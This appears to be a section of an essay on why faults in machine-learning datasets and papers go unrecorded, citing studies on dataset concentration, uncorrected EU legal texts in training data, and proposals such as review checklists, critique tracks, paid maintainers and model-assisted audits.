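In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that between 2015 and 2020, machine-learning researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets and often borrowed them from other tasks. Koch told AIhub (*The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, 2022) that the study covered about 130 tasks, and that datasets from about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all use. Language researchers created datasets more often than the other groups studied and borrowed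 fewer.

Other counts show similar concentration. *DataFinder* (2023), which describes a system for recommending datasets, reports that in every field it covers, more than half of the papers using public data used at least one of the five most popular datasets. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that a few datasets dominate research on recommender systems, while many others rarely appear. Use was less concentrated in the 20 summarisation papers that Gehrmann and colleagues examined, where only five used the most popular dataset, CNN/DailyMail.

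When research concentrates on a few datasets, the popular ones become hard to abandon. Koch suggests that researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but still use the familiar one to give their paper legitimacy. He also stresses that the study did not test whether this concentration has distorted scientific progress.

Concentration on popular datasets can explain why people keep using a faulty dataset, but not why its faults go unrecorded. It should make people more willing to record faults, because a note on a popular dataset's card helps more users. Yang and colleagues found that popular datasets do tend to have fuller cards, but XSum was popular and its card did not mention the dataset's best-known fault.

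### Ownership and places to report faults

Once a dataset's builders move on to other work, it is often unclear who should look after it. Longjohn and colleagues, drawing partly on their experience running a dataset repository, write that datasets quite often lose their connection with their creators. They also cite a survey in which 69% of more than 1,800 text datasets had no licence specified on Hugging Face. Anyone who wants to publish a corrected copy of one of these datasets must first find out whether they are allowed to.

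Errors in published machine-learning papers are also hard to correct, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. Journals can attach a correction to an article, but the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no procedure for this, so criticism ends up in blog posts, on social media or in comments on a review site.

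A researcher found that the makers of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one, but documented this only on Twitter, saying the research community would not value a paper about it. The paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from several websites.

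Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. Most of their examples concern methods and theory, not datasets.

People can report faults in datasets, but their reports are scattered across websites. *DCA-Bench* (2024), which tests how well language models can find faults in datasets, draws on GitHub and Kaggle discussion threads where people had reported wrong annotations, missing explanations and documentation that did not match the files. A popular dataset may have pages on several such sites, and someone who uses one site may never see the reports on another.

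Hugging Face lets users propose changes to a dataset's card, but the pages that Rondina and colleagues checked there still had no errata. So a lack of places to report faults can only partly explain why they go unrecorded.

### Who does the work and who benefits

Another explanation for why faults go unrecorded and uncorrected is that the person who finds one has to do the work of reporting it, while the benefit is spread over many later users. In an invented example, a researcher finds a fault while writing a paper and allows for it in the results. If nobody reports the fault, 20 of the 200 people who later use the dataset will each spend 10 hours discovering it again.

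| Hypothetical hours | Card entry | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work for the finder | 5 | 150 |
| Time saved for the finder | 0 | 0 |
| Time saved for later users | 200 | 200 |
| Overall gain | 195 | 50 |

Both options benefit the field but take the finder's time. If only 2 of the 20 people learned of the finder's work, they would save a total of 20 hours. The card entry would still be worth writing, but the corrected version would take more time than it saved. However, these figures leave out people who never notice the fault and publish wrong results. A corrected version would protect them better than a note they may not read.

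Other counts in the 66-paper survey also fit this explanation, because practices that help persuade reviewers were far more common than those that mainly help later researchers. Researchers tested on several datasets in 47 of 56 papers and had people assess the output in 48 of 66. They released the model's outputs on the test set with only 2 of 65 papers, and the raters' individual judgements with only 1 of 48. Sharing files that already exist takes little time, so effort cannot be the only obstacle.

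None of the 48 papers with human ratings included a calculation of how many ratings the study needed, although one would have made their results more convincing.

Poor documentation can harm later users of a dataset. Of the 53 practitioners Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed, 11 reported problems caused by poor documentation across organisations. These problems could lead a team to discard part or all of a dataset, and teams mostly discovered them by chance.

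### When a missing note or correction may not matter

A fault missing from a dataset's card may still be recorded in a research paper or an issue tracker. A specialist will probably find it there, but a newcomer may not know to look. It can also be hard to tell whether a published criticism applies to a particular result. A quarter of the submissions that Magnusson and colleagues analysed had no link to the data they used, which can leave readers unsure which version it was.

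Some faults do not change a user's conclusions. The revision of Humanity's Last Exam, for example, hardly changed the models' ranking. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish between choosing the best model and measuring how good it is. A fault that lowers every score equally does not affect the choice of model, but it makes every model look worse than it is.

Somebody still has to check whether a known fault matters. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a formula in the 2020 paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which calculates how far a system's output shifts when it generates several answers and keeps the best. Later studies treated the formula as exact, but it gives only an upper limit. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether the correct calculation changes the original results.

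Frequent revision also causes problems. Versions can conflict, as they do for CoNLL-2003, and each new release means rerunning older systems. It therefore makes sense to release corrections together in numbered versions, but maintainers can add a note to the dataset card straight away.

### Official corrections that do not reach copies

A correction can exist without copies of the original linking to it. In European Union law, for example, if an act contains a mistake, the *Official Journal* publishes the right wording in a separate notice, called a corrigendum, and leaves the original publication unchanged.

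In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched EurlexResources, a collection of legal texts used to train language models, for passages that had received official corrections. Of the 2,082 passages that the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) still had the wrong wording. For example, the French version of one directive gives one year as the minimum time for keeping certain records, but the corrected minimum is two years. In a random sample of 100 such errors, 46 corrections changed something substantial, such as a figure, the authority responsible or the scope of a rule.

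A rate this high is less surprising given that EurlexResources contains acts as they were first published and Gracia found no corrigenda in the files checked. Nearly all the errors were therefore bound to remain. The corrections were official, free and public, but they did not help people who used the copied texts, because nothing in the copies mentioned them. Someone who downloads XSum has the same problem if the only warning is in a research paper.

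Gracia then tested whether labels would help by giving five language models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages and asking which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. When each version was dated and the corrigendum was labelled as a corrigendum, they did so 93% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but the result shows that most of the models could use this information when given it.

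A warning in one place does not reach everyone. Gracia found that 212 of 397 retracted scientific papers received new citations a year or more after retraction. OpenAlex, the database that supplied the citations, marks 392 of the 397 as retracted.

These figures need some caution. One AI model, Claude, made the study's judgements, and the only human reviewer was a law student who checked the legal examples and a few of the models' answers. The search rule behind the 95.5% failed its first accuracy check and passed after Gracia revised it. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. A corrigendum settles which wording is right, whereas researchers often disagree about whether a label is wrong.

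### Giving credit for corrections

A card entry takes little work, so a small reward may be enough to encourage people to write one. Longjohn and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, which would also help, and want repositories to supply a ready-made citation with each one so that creators receive credit for the dataset as well as for the paper about it. A corrected version with its own identifier could earn citations for the people who made it. Citations are less suited to rewarding someone who adds three sentences to a card, but the card could name its contributors.

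Conferences can also treat corrections as research. In 2026, NeurIPS changed the name and scope of its datasets track. *Introducing the Evaluations & Datasets Track at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) invites audits of existing datasets and improvements to existing tests, and tells authors they need not beat earlier results.

The track's *Reviewing Guidelines*, also from NeurIPS (2026), have separate criteria for papers on dataset documentation and auditing. To count as original, such a paper should offer documentation standards, auditing protocols or frameworks that go beyond existing ones. New insights and the exposure of failures also count under the general criteria. A large audit such as Jin and Zhu's review of database queries could qualify, but a routine correction or a better card for an old dataset probably would not. Authors were due to receive decisions in September 2026, so it is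 too early to tell whether the new scope has led to more corrections.

### Adding questions to review checklists

Checklists can reach researchers who use datasets but do not write about them. Magnusson and colleagues found signs that authors reported more details of their experiments after language-processing conferences introduced a checklist. Submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with a "yes" for every item did worse than this trend predicted, which suggests that some authors answered carelessly. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors said they had provided code for 39% of submissions, but the figure fell to 28% when at least one reviewer checked.

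Winata and colleagues add that reviewers often lack the time, tools or guidance to use the information authors provide about datasets. NeurIPS now gives reviewers an automated report on whether a dataset's links work and its required fields are present. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warned authors that submissions without the required responsible-AI fields would be flagged during review.

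These rules apply to people who submit new datasets, whereas all 66 papers in the survey reported results from models. Conferences could better reach the people who write such papers by asking everyone who submits a paper whether they found a fault in a dataset they used and, if so, where they reported it. Reviewers could check a link to the report in seconds. The conference should publish the answer with the paper, unlike the language-processing conferences, which did not publish their checklist answers. One question would add little work, whereas Gehrmann and colleagues warn that asking for much more documentation could discourage people from writing dataset papers.

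### Opening a conference track for critiques

Schaeffer and colleagues want machine-learning conferences to review and publish refutations and critiques in a separate track, with the original authors taking part in the review. Such a track would suit findings that overturn published conclusions, such as an audit that reorders a leaderboard, but it would be a slow way to report 20 wrong labels. It would also need reviewers, and conferences already have too few for the papers they receive. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025.

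Publishing a critique does not ensure that users of the original work see it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a reply to a well-known paper, published in the journal *Distill*, that has 2% as many citations as the original. A critique of a dataset would therefore need a link on the download page. Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in the NeurIPS position paper track in 2025. The track that NeurIPS expanded the following year covers critiques of datasets and tests, but not the broader range of research that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to include.

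### Paying maintainers

A paid maintainer could answer fault reports, settle disputed labels and release numbered versions. Koch calls for governments and companies to fund the creation of datasets, which can cost millions of dollars, and these grants could include money for upkeep. Because research is concentrated on a small number of datasets, a few maintainers could look after those behind a large share of published results.

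The case for paid maintainers is based on argument rather than trial evidence. Funding could also prolong the use of datasets that researchers should retire, such as CNN/DailyMail for summarisation. A maintenance grant should therefore include a regular decision on whether the dataset still suits its main uses.

### Using models to make audits cheaper

Language models have made finding faults in datasets much less work. Jin and Zhu's team used an agent to audit BIRD, and Gracia, working alone, used an AI model to check thousands of corrections against four large collections of text. But six of Gracia's accuracy checks failed, so people still need to verify what such audits find.

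Making audits easier also does not address the problem that the 66-paper survey measured. Nineteen papers had already identified problems with their data, but hardly any added to the documentation. If audits find many more faults and nobody reviews or posts the results, the backlog will grow. Models would be more useful if, after finding a fault, they also listed the affected items, drafted the card entry and prepared the proposal for the dataset's maintainers. A person would still have to check the output, but in the hypothetical example this might cut the finder's work from five hours to one.
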